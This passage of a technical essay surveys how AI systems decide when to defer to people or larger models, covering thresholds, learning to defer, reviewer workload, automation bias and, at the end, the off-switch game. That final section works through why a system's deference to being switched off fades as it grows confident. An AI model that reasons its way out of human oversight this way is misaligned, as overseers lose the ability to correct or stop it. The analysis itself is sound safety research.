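- **Delay:** the cost of getting the evidence, plus the expected loss of the best choice after seeing it.
- **Hand over:** the cost of involving someone else, plus the expected loss from that person's errors.

For the original five samples, keeping the folder, which is the better of the two actions, has a total of 15.1. Asking the owner has a total of 5, and delaying has a total of 4.4 plus the cost of the evidence. The agent should therefore delay only if the evidence costs less than 0.6.

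The calculation includes only possibilities that the samples represent. If all five networks ignore the field for legal holds, the calculation assigns no value to checking for a legal hold.

### Coverage and selective risk

Designers often can't quantify exactly how much harm errors cause, but they can measure how much errors fall as the system defers more cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

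*An Efficient Confidence Measure-Based Evaluation Metric for Breast Cancer Screening* (Tabassum, 2020) measured both with a small Bayesian neural network that classified breast lumps in X-ray images as benign or malignant. An ordinary network first reduced each image to 512 features, which the Bayesian network used as input. The system drew 1,000 posterior samples and accepted an answer only if a minimum share of them gave it a probability of at least 50%.

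The average cost of a threshold depends on both measures. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, use this formula:

average cost = cost of an error × selective risk × coverage + cost of deferral × (1 − coverage)

The table applies it to Tabassum's results, counting a deferral as 1.

| Share of samples that must agree | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost if an error costs 5 | Average cost if an error costs 20 |
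|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100% | 18% | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| 55% | 91% | 15% | 0.77 | 2.82 |
| 75% | 24% | 6% | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 85% | 8% | 4% | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for a deferral, the best of these thresholds lets the system decide 91% of the images. If it is 20 times, the strictest threshold is best, but its total penalty is only 2% lower than that of sending every image to a doctor. A real clinic would also need separate penalties for missed cancers and false alarms.

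Selecting the same number of images at random left the ordinary network's accuracy at about 80%, so the improvement came from choosing the right images. When at least 95% of the samples had to agree, the system made no decisions.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

At the strictest threshold in the table, the system made a decision on about 28 of 339 images. One error in 28 is a rate of 4%, but that result alone is also compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, at 95% confidence. Tabassum repeated the test on five splits of the data, which makes the estimate more reliable, but a designer who needs a firm limit on the error rate still has to allow for chance.

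Suppose the disk agent's designers want to be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of its deletions are wrong. They set a threshold and test it on folders the agent did not see in training. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct deletions in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. They therefore need 59 test deletions with no errors, or 93 with one.

This holds for a threshold fixed in advance. If the designers try many thresholds and keep the one with the best result, that result may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) solves this by searching for the threshold in a limited number of steps and dividing the permitted chance of failure among them. With ten steps, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure instead of 5%, and the number of error-free deletions needed rises from 59 to 104. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed an error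 rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the system answered almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average loss instead. For wrong actions, it picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(wrong actions among n test cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

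where α is the highest acceptable rate. With 999 test cases and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through nine wrong actions. With 99 test cases, it may let through none. The result limits the chance that the next case ends in a wrong action, averaged over the random choice of test cases. It does not limit selective risk. If the agent acts on only 10% of folders, wrong actions in 1% of all cases mean that 10% of its actions are wrong.

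Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the test cases, so neither holds under distribution shift. Suppose 2% of the agent's deletions were wrong in testing, when no folder was under a legal hold. The company's lawyers then put holds on a tenth of the folders, and people need 90% of those. If the agent is still confident about deleting all the folders, its error rate rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% = 10.8%. The guarantee does not reflect this increase, because its calculation uses only the old folders.

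### Deferral as a learned label

A system can also learn from examples which cases to defer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a language model with three possible outputs, yes, no and "to be decided" (TBD). The training data were mostly pairs of sentences from public datasets. The label was yes if the first sentence supported the second, no if it contradicted it, and TBD if it did neither. For example, a report that a manager approved one project does not establish that she approved all of them.

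A learned label marks cases where the evidence is insufficient, which the model can predict with high confidence, while a threshold marks cases where the model's confidence is low, even if the evidence is clear to a person. In principle, the disk agent could learn that a 90-day access log is never enough to tell whether an annual audit needs a folder. But the labels also fix one standard of sufficient evidence during training. If deletion later becomes riskier, the designers can raise a threshold immediately, whereas new labels require retraining.

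Chandrasekaran's model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It answered yes or no in 2,872 (about 20%) of the 14,064 cases it should have deferred, and it deferred 2,878 cases that had a clear answer. For an agent, answering when it should defer is usually the worse mistake, because it can lead to an action that the evidence doesn't support.

The study then added thresholds to the trained model. Its main measure was macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. Macro F1 was 0.825 on all cases and about 0.863 on the 90% that remained after removing the least confident cases. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the second leaves out the hardest cases. Thresholds based on the highest probability, entropy or the margin gave almost the same results.

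The study doesn't show whether the learned label is better than a threshold alone. Its baseline without a TBD label scored only 0.495, but it had to answer yes or no every time, so it got every TBD case wrong. A fair comparison would require training a separate yes-or-no model and letting it abstain when its confidence was low. Chandrasekaran leaves this to future work.

### Penalties for wrong answers

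Many benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then only help. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

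p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so guessing when p is below the target lowers the expected score. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score whenever p is above 67%.

This is Chow's rule expressed as a test score. Compared with asking, the disk agent gains 5 points for a correct deletion and loses 95 for a wrong one. The ratio of loss to gain is 19, which is the penalty for a 95% target.

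Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it causes in practice, but that this harm varies too much between uses for a general benchmark. They want the confidence target written into the instructions because developers would otherwise struggle to agree on one. An agent's designers have an easier task because they only need to set penalties for their own application.

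Two later evaluations use such penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error, which makes answering worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more, but it doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how cautious they are by default. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) states the penalty in the prompt and changes only that number between runs, which shows whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. An agent needs to be able to adjust its caution this way if its designers plan to describe how serious errors are in its instructions instead of enforcing a threshold in code.

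### Whether a better uncertainty score changes what the system defers

Gaus and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters for a robot that acts only when it is sure what a person is doing. They compared seven scores, including entropy, the margin, two scores from Monte Carlo dropout, and the entropy of a three-network ensemble. To make the comparison fair, they set each threshold so that every score deferred the same share of cases.

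On EGO4D, a set of videos from head-worn cameras, the other six scores led to the same decision to act or defer as plain entropy in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. These figures slightly overstate the similarity, because any two scores that accept most cases will often agree. If each score deferred 20% of cases, 98% agreement would mean that about one in 20 deferred cases differed. That is still a small difference, given that the methods need 30 runs or three networks.

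The threshold had a much larger effect than the choice of uncertainty score. The error rate was 36.5% when the system acted on every case and 19.9% when it acted only on the most confident 10%. Replacing entropy with the margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a simple simulation of a robot passing through a narrow space, collisions rose from 7% to 35% as the threshold let the robot act more often. When the robot acted equally often, the four main scores led to similar numbers of collisions. The simulation assigned activities to steering movements arbitrarily, so it illustrates the consequences of errors but does not model a realistic robot.

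A gate also needs a reasonably accurate model. When Gaus and colleagues trained on less data, the scores ranked errors reliably only above an accuracy of about 33%, 58% or 70%, depending on the dataset. Tabassum similarly found that stricter thresholds raised accuracy as expected only when the underlying network was more than 80% accurate.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) found larger differences between methods. The system marked which pixels in a retinal photograph belonged to blood vessels, and it could defer individual pixels. One measure of uncertainty was the mutual information from 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The other, test-time augmentation, ran an ordinary network on six flipped or rotated copies of the image and measured how much the predictions varied.

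Maganti combined each measure with three deferral rules. The first used one threshold for all images, and the second deferred the same share of pixels in every image. The third multiplied the uncertainty by how close the average prediction was to 50%, then applied a threshold.

| Uncertainty measure | Deferral rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate on accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | One threshold | 33.4% | 26.5% |
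| Dropout | Same share per image | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Dropout | Weighted by closeness to 50% | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Augmentation | One threshold | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Augmentation | Same share per image | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Augmentation | Weighted by closeness to 50% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

The rows defer different numbers of pixels, so it is more informative to compare them with deferral fixed at 10% of pixels. With dropout, errors fell by 14.7% under a single threshold and by 38.6% under the weighted rule. Switching from dropout to augmentation under the weighted rule increased the reduction only to 43.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from taking the average prediction into account instead of relying on mutual information alone.

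The advantage of augmentation over dropout is uncertain. In the main results, the chance that a misclassified pixel had higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one was 0.881 for augmentation and 0.722 for dropout. Another table in the paper gives 0.838 for dropout with the same number of runs, which would make the gap much smaller. The main test also used only 20 images. However, augmentation was about three times as fast. It may also suit this task because errors tend to occur at the edges of vessels, where rotating the image can change the prediction.

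### When a gate only makes a system answer less

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, tested a gate on medical exam questions with four options. Their system averages 15 runs of Monte Carlo dropout, applies temperature scaling and converts the entropy H into a confidence score, where K is the number of options:

confidence = 1 − H / log K

If the score is below a threshold, the question goes to a clinician. With four options, the most likely option must have a probability between 85% and 91% for the score to be 0.7, depending on how the remaining probability is divided, so the score is not the probability of being right.

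The main outcome was the rate of harmful errors, meaning wrong answers given with at least 0.8 confidence on questions about serious matters such as diagnosis or drug doses. Keyword rules identified those questions. The table gives the results for PubMedBERT, a medical language model, with coverage and accuracy at a threshold of 0.7.

| Method | Harmful errors | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted questions |
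|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.6% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| Temperature scaling alone | 1.2% | 21.7% | 72.1% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 10.0% | 81.8% |

The full system looks much safer mainly because it accepts far fewer questions. Hossain and colleagues report that it ranked right and wrong answers no better than the original model did. Its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.392, compared with 0.376 for the original. Setting a stricter threshold on the original model would therefore have given about the same accuracy at 10% coverage, without the extra runs. At that coverage, nearly one in five accepted answers was still wrong.

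A low rate of harmful errors can be misleading when the system accepts very few questions. With another model, BioBERT, the full system reduced harmful errors on a second exam from 21.7% to zero, but it accepted only about 2 of the 973 questions.

Deep ensembles, a different uncertainty method, improved the ranking in one of their tests, which used questions about medical research papers. The ensembles had a lower average selective risk than the full system for all four models, for example 0.345 against 0.399 for BioBERT. Training several networks can therefore improve the choice of which cases a system defers, whereas dropout and temperature scaling mostly changed how many it deferred.

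Setting the threshold based on the consequences of errors and deferrals is probably a better first step for designers than replacing the uncertainty method. Comparisons between methods should hold coverage fixed, because any method can look safer by deferring more. Gaus and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to tasks where some errors are more serious than others or where errors build up over several steps, and both are common for AI agents.

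### Gates on unfamiliar cases

The answers accepted by the medical gate were less accurate when the questions came from a different exam. Hossain and colleagues trained PubMedBERT on questions from an Indian entrance exam and also tested it on questions from the US licensing exam. At a threshold of 0.7, 82% of the accepted answers were right on the Indian exam but only 54% on the US exam. The gate accepted fewer US questions, about 25 out of 973, but a confidence of 0.7 no longer indicated the same accuracy.

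The system's average confidence also hardly changed when the researchers altered a number in a question, such as a laboratory value, even though a clinician would notice the difference.

Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activities out of the training data and checked whether the robot's classifier was less confident on them. On EGO4D, the chance that an unseen activity had a higher entropy than a familiar one was 0.35, worse than guessing. The average top probability was 74% for unseen activities and 66% for familiar ones, so a gate would have deferred the familiar activities more often. This is probably because the unseen activities looked like ones in the training data.

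The paper also reports that its gate reduced the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5% on videos with half the frames missing. Those figures can't both be right if the gate still accepted about 80% of cases, as it did on normal videos. Even if every deferred case had been an error, only about 29% of all predictions would have been wrong.

In Maganti's tests on retinal photographs from two other collections, the vessel maps were less accurate, but the uncertainty scores ranked errors almost as well as before. With slight artificial noise and blur, however, deferral reduced errors by only 7.9%, instead of 45.6%.

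Maganti recommends that hospitals keep checking a small labeled sample to see how well the scores rank errors, and review whole images instead of single pixels if the ranking gets worse. Similarly, the disk agent's designers could ask owners about a random sample of the folders the agent is about to delete. The sample should include folders with very high confidence scores, because a confidence threshold would never send those to a person for review.

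## What happens to a deferred decision

A confidence threshold can stop the disk agent from deleting a folder, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. The agent can ask a person, consult a stronger model, take a safe default action or put the folder in a queue for later review. Any of these can turn out worse than acting on the agent's own answer.

### Choosing where to send it

Suppose again that deleting a needed folder loses 100 points, that asking its owner loses 5, and that the chance someone needs it is 24.4%. This time the disk will be full in two hours. After that, the company loses 10 points an hour because it can't save new orders. The owner usually takes eight hours to reply.

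| Option | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder now | 0.244 × 100 | 24.4 |
| Consult a stronger model with the same evidence, then delete | 1 + 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Ask the owner and wait | 5 + 6 × 10 | 65 |
| Queue it for a reviewer who looks 16 hours later | 5 + 14 × 10 | 145 |
| Delete temporary files, then ask the owner | 2 + 5 | 7 |

The last row assumes that the temporary files take 2 points of work to recreate and that deleting them frees enough space for a day. Without that option, the agent should delete the folder because waiting does more harm, even though there is almost a one in four chance that someone needs it.

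If the disk had space for another month, asking the owner would lose only 5 points. A queue would then be just as good, and the owner could deal with several folders at once. The stronger model is worth using if it might pick up something that the small one missed, such as an email about an audit. In the table, both models produce the same estimate from the same log, so the agent gains nothing from the stronger one.

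A default action is safe only if it does little harm and leaves enough time for a better decision. Doing nothing often fails this test. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain may stop in the fast lane. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested small decision models in the video game Doom. One of them stood still through all three games it played alone. It never died, but it opened no doors and got no closer to the exit.

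### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for who receives the deferred decision. *Predict Responsibly* gives the example of a system that checks skin images for melanoma and is inaccurate on unpigmented tumors. A threshold would send those images to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the system should answer despite its uncertainty.

The paper's remedy, learning to defer, trains the system to minimize the errors of the whole arrangement:

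total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × loss from the system's answer + s × loss from the recipient's answer]

Here, s is 1 if the system hands over a case and 0 if it decides the case itself. Older methods replace the recipient's loss with a constant. The paper proves that learning to defer is equivalent to these methods when the recipient's loss is the same in every case, so Chow's rule is a special case of learning to defer.

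If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the system should hand over whenever the recipient is more likely to be right. Compare this with a fixed threshold of 80% in four cases where the recipient is a technician:

1. For a folder of thumbnails, the agent has a 97% chance of being right and the technician 90%. The agent decides under both rules.
2. For an old database backup, the agent has a 60% chance and the technician 95%. Both rules hand it over.
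3. For a set of payroll exports, the agent has a 65% chance and the technician, who knows nothing about payroll, 55%. The threshold hands it over, but the agent should decide.
4. For a folder that the technician set up last week, the agent has a 90% chance and the technician 99%. The threshold lets the agent decide, but it should hand over.

If the four cases are equally common, the threshold gives an average error rate of 15.75%, slightly worse than the 15.25% from asking the technician every time. Learning to defer gives 11% and takes no more of the technician's time than the threshold. No fixed threshold can match this, because the agent is less confident in case 3 than in case 4, and the best one gives 13.25%.

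When asking carries a penalty, the expected gain has to exceed it. If an error loses 100 points, handing over case 4 saves 9 points on average, so it is worthwhile if a request loses 5 points but not if it loses 10.

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a widely used training method that adds a "defer" output to the classifier and rewards that output on every training example the expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the classifier learns to defer exactly the cases where the expert is more likely to be right than it is.

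The main practical difficulty is getting records of decisions by the experts who receive deferred cases. Many deferral methods need every expert's answer to every training example. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this by using conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. If the set contains a single answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks an expert whose past mistakes suggest they suit the case. Each expert's record can come from a different set of examples.

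### Whether doctors and AI do better together

Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, tested handover with real doctors' assessments. Their data covered 3,652 patients with ovarian tumors, and 66 doctors had judged the ultrasound images, with about 14 judging each examination. The AI classified each tumor as benign or malignant, and the cases it classified with the lowest confidence were referred to doctors. The researchers then counted errors by both the AI and the doctors.

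Doctors and AI together did better than either alone, but past a certain share of referrals, involving the doctors more often made the results worse. The best results came when the AI decided 60% of the cases with one method and 95% with temperature scaling. On images from ultrasound machines that the AI had not seen in training, the combined F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, was about 4% higher than for doctors or AI alone, and the combination took only a quarter of the doctors' time.

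These peaks are probably slightly too high, because Konuk and colleagues chose the best confidence measure for each method from its test results. They also warn that a threshold chosen at familiar hospitals may not suit new ones, where the system needed more help from doctors.

Bayesian methods made little difference here. Over the range in which the AI decided at least half the cases, an ordinary network scored 0.394 out of a possible 0.5 on familiar hospitals, and a deep ensemble scored 0.390. On unfamiliar hospitals, the ensemble scored 0.380 and the ordinary network 0.368.

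One possible reason is that the same images are hard for networks and for people. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) found on two medical tasks that which weights were made random affected how closely a network's uncertainty matched that of human experts. They use this to select the random weights that most improve the joint decision. A designer who selected them by the network's accuracy alone might get a network that defers mainly on images where doctors are also uncertain.

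### When reviewers run out of time

So far the recipient's accuracy has not depended on how many cases arrive. In practice it may fall when the agent asks too often. Suppose the agent handles 200 folders a day:

| Agent's confidence | Folders | Chance of error | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 80% to 95% | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Above 95% | 120 | 2% | 2.4 |

Without review, the agent makes 18.4 errors a day. One reviewer can check 50 folders a day carefully and gets 2% of them wrong. With a threshold of 80%, the reviewer receives 40 folders and makes 0.8 errors, while the agent makes 6.4 on the rest, for a total of 7.2.

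The designers then raise the threshold to 95% to be safer, and the reviewer receives 80 folders. If hurrying raises the reviewer's error rate to 12%, the reviewer makes 9.6 errors and the agent makes 2.4, which raises the total to 12. Designers who measured only selective risk would see the agent's error rate fall from 4% to 2% and conclude that the change had worked, even though total errors had risen.

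If the reviewer refuses to hurry, the backlog grows by 30 folders a day. After five days it contains 150 folders, or three days of work. Delays can become long even before the reviewer is overloaded. If folders arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time until a decision as

1 / (folders the reviewer can check per day − folders arriving per day)

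This is a tenth of a day with 40 arrivals, but a full day with 49.

Designers can avoid overload by fixing the number of requests, then choosing a threshold that produces that number. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes this as common practice and notes that the deferral cost in the usual formula can be set to keep requests within a budget. In the example, the next folder in line after the first 40 has a 10% chance of error if the agent decides and 2% if the reviewer does. If an error loses 100 points, a careful review of that folder saves 8 points on average, so the company should pay for more reviewing time if it costs less than that.

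Research on learning to defer long neglected limits on how many cases each person can take, according to both *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). The second paper estimates how likely each analyst is to misjudge each alert about possible fraud, then searches for the best assignment that keeps every analyst within their limit. This method outperformed simpler ones in tests with nine simulated analysts. Simulation is common in this field because few datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases. *FiFAR* (2023), a public dataset, contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts, with a limit on how many cases each can take.

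### What moderation reviews are worth

Content moderators face the same choice at a much larger scale. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether texts and videos broke moderation rules, then trained a small model to predict which judgments were wrong. The small model used the language model's probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear rule. These answers can help decide who should receive a deferred case, since a senior moderator can judge an ambiguous video but only the people who write the policy can fix an unclear rule.

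In this study, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so it was worthwhile only if the judgment had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. For GPT-4o mini on the text data, an entropy threshold sent 339 judgments to reviewers. The paper's accuracy scores imply that about 117 of them (35%) were wrong, so the reviews cost more than they saved. The trained predictor sent only 148, of which about 105 (71%) were wrong.

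The reported savings are too large, however. The paper gives a total cost of $127 with no reviews and $38 with the predictor, but at the stated cost ratio the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The cause seems to be a formula that credits each caught error twice, once by leaving it out of the errors and again by subtracting its cost. Without the double credit, the total is about $118 with the predictor, or 7% less than with no reviews, and about $212 with the entropy threshold. For two of the nine language models on the video data, using the predictor cost more than having no reviews, even by the paper's own figures. The calculation also assumes that human reviewers are always right.

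### Changing the rule when the cases change

Learning to defer relies on predicting both the system's accuracy and the recipient's, and distribution shift can make both predictions wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that a system should switch between deferral rules according to its epistemic uncertainty. They tested two such approaches on fraud detection, where criminals keep changing their methods, and report that both outperformed earlier approaches while respecting limits on the analysts' workload.

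An earlier thesis by the first author, Pearson's *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), describes the two approaches in detail. Switching sends alerts that don't resemble the training data to an analyst, and uses learning to defer to choose between the classifier and the analysts for the rest. Discounting uses learning to defer for every alert, but moves its predictions toward 50% when the alert is unfamiliar. In both approaches, a program then finds the best assignment of alerts that keeps every analyst within their limit.

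Pearson simulated shift by adding noise to a fifth of the test alerts. The results below show the average cost of errors per 100 alerts when five simulated analysts decided 40% of the alerts. "Least confident" means handing over the alerts the classifier was least sure about.

| Noise | Switching | Discounting | Learning to defer | Least confident | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In numerical fields | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
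| In categorical fields | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, switching cost 18% less than learning to defer. At that level, the classifier was no better than guessing on the noisy alerts, so sending them all to people was a good policy. With noise only in the numerical fields, the differences were mostly within the margin of error. Switching also did better under high noise than under medium noise, probably because very strange alerts are easier to recognize. A system that relies on noticing changes may therefore have more trouble with mild ones.

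Across a larger set of tests, learning to defer outperformed the least-confident rule in 94% of scenarios with milder noise and many handovers, but did worse in 78% of scenarios with medium or high noise. Although it is more sophisticated, it may not be the better choice for a company that expects its cases to change.

The simulated analysts were more accurate than the classifier on average, which favors any rule that sends them unfamiliar cases. Real analysts might be as confused as the classifier by a new kind of fraud. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also sends unfamiliar cases to people, but cautions that an algorithm may still do better on cases that differ only slightly from its training data. It therefore tunes how unfamiliar a case must be before a person takes over.

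### When to call a larger model

A larger model is usually available within seconds and doesn't get tired. Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, study a small model that answers first and a larger one that takes over when the small model's confidence is below a threshold θ. If the larger model were always right, raising θ could only reduce errors. If it also makes mistakes, the error rate is

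error(θ) = errors by the small model above θ + ε × share of questions below θ

where ε is the larger model's average error rate. Raising θ a little helps only if the small model's error rate at that level of confidence is higher than ε. For example, if the larger model is wrong 10% of the time, passing it questions on which the small model is wrong only 5% of the time adds errors as well as cost.

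Each additional handover requires more computation, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps errors within the permitted limit. For classification, each class has its own threshold. The reported reductions in computation are up to 97% in some tests.

The formula assumes that the two models' errors are independent, but the same questions are often hard for both. The larger model might be wrong on 10% of all questions but on 35% of those the small model is unsure about. If the small model is wrong on 40% of these, deferring them to the larger model reduces the error rate on them by 5 percentage points, not the 30 expected if errors were independent. A developer should therefore measure the larger model's accuracy on the deferred questions.

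Bailo's experiments test whether a model's confidence can identify which decisions it should hand over. Several small models chose commands in Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. Out of 600 choices, each model handed the 30% it was least confident about to Qwen3.6, a larger model that reasons before answering and was 69% accurate by itself. Accuracy means agreement with a set of fixed rules for playing the game. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

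| Small model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% handed over | Gain over random handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

Kev and Strands were at least as accurate as either version of Laya, but their confidence was nearly useless for choosing which decisions to hand over. A developer who picked the small model by accuracy alone would have chosen Kev and gained nothing over random handover. The base version of Laya gained 13 points when Bailo chose the model and the handover rate on separate games. That gain fell to 7 points when the answer options appeared in random order, so Laya's confidence was useful partly because of the order of the options.

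Laya's confidence also didn't identify individual mistakes. It was high in fights, which the model handled well, and low at exits, which the model handled badly, but among situations of the same type it predicted mistakes no better than chance. A fixed list of situations to hand over would probably have worked about as well.

Another small model, which Bailo had trained on the game, was 86% accurate alone. Handing 30% of its decisions to the larger model lowered accuracy to 84%. The small model's confidence was informative, but the larger model was less accurate. Learning to defer is designed to avoid this situation.

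The benefit was much less clear in live play. The game needed a decision every half second, but in most versions of the system the larger model took 9 to 29 seconds to respond, so its plans were based on an outdated view of the game. The player did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games. When a simple rule had the player explore whenever the system would have consulted the larger model, the player covered about as much of the map but died more often, 2.7 times per game compared with 1.3. With only three games for each version, the difference in deaths may be due to chance.

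Closed doors stopped the larger model's plans 25 times. In 17 of those cases, it inferred that the door was locked and went to look for a key. Its input did not include whether doors were locked, so trying the door would have been more useful than reasoning about it.

### How often an agent should ask

Bailo reports that ReDAct, the agent that defers to a larger model when uncertain, matched the larger model's performance on two benchmarks while deferring about 15% of its decisions. The moderation predictor sent about 16% of its text judgments to people. In these tests, the larger model or the people were always available, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents in commercial use stop to ask, or how often they should.

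An agent that makes 200 decisions a day and defers 15% of them would send its owner 30 requests. Suppose 29 of these are for deletions that turn out to be harmless. An owner who approves all 30 without looking is right 97% of the time, but also approves the one harmful deletion. Every risky deletion would still be recorded as checked by a person. The more harmless requests the agent sends, the more reasonable it seems to approve them without looking. The designers could test for this habit by occasionally including a request to delete a folder they know is needed, with the deletion itself disabled.

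### Automation bias

People may also accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. This does the most damage on deferred decisions, because the machine is least likely to get those right. In the database backup example, the agent had a 60% chance of being right and the technician 95%. If the agent shows its answer and the technician copies it half the time, the technician's accuracy falls to 77.5%. The same habit would do no harm with the thumbnails, where the agent is right 97% of the time.

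One response is to tell people when the AI's prediction is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a study of screening mammograms by Kim, Bahl and colleagues. Their system sorted the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and advised radiologists to rely on their own judgment in the uncertain ones. Radiologists detected 61.7% of cancers without AI, 73.3% with a standard AI tool and 95% with the new system. The share of their negative readings that were correct rose from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with the new system.

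These effects are large, but they come from a conference presentation and do not show how much of the gain came from reduced automation bias. The sample must also have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, because a third of the negative readings without AI were missed cancers, whereas fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer. Radiologists who see many reliable negatives in a row might respond differently to the advice. The researchers call for larger studies in more varied populations.

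Another option is to get the person's judgment before showing the AI's. Konuk and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which the AI and a less experienced doctor assess the patient at the same time. If they disagree or the AI abstains, an expert decides. The results depended less on the choice of AI method and threshold than when the AI went first, but the arrangement takes more of the doctors' time. The disk agent could similarly show the owner the access log and ask "Who still uses this folder?" instead of "May I delete this folder?"

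## Whether uncertainty about its goals makes a system defer to people

So far the disk agent has been uncertain about a fact, whether anyone still needs a folder. It can also be uncertain about what people want. Suppose it has established that nobody will open last year's payroll files again. The managers may still prefer paying for storage to destroying a record of what the company paid its staff. A Bayesian neural network that predicts which folders people open does not represent this uncertainty, because the designers assign the points for each outcome separately.

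Uncertainty about what a user wants and uncertainty about facts call for different sources of information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that looking up documents cannot settle what a user meant by an incomplete instruction, and that asking users about facts they may not know uses up the few questions they will tolerate.

Some researchers hope that a system unsure of what people want will let them stop or correct it, even without a rule requiring it to.

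### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of how uncertainty about its goals could lead a system to defer to people. A robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.

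Suppose the action is worth 10 points with a probability of 0.6 and −20 points with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who never makes mistakes would allow only the good action, so waiting would be worth 6. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

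The robot should therefore wait if e is below about 43%. If the overseer flipped a coin, waiting would earn the robot −1 point on average, halfway between the scores for acting and switching off. Waiting is useful only because the overseer's choice contains information about what the action is worth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational overseer's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps for the same reason any valuable information does, and here the information comes from whether the person switches the robot off.

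In their model, an imperfect overseer makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, rather than erring at a fixed rate. Someone with a 12% chance of wrongly blocking an action worth 10 points would have only a 1.8% chance of wrongly allowing one worth −20 points. This is plausible for an attentive person but not for one who approves requests without reading them. According to Benavoli and colleagues, the irrational person in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) always picks the worse option, which would make waiting worth −8 points in the example.

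### Why deference fades as the system learns

Suppose the robot learns more about the person and becomes 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the overseer is wrong less than about 2% of the time.

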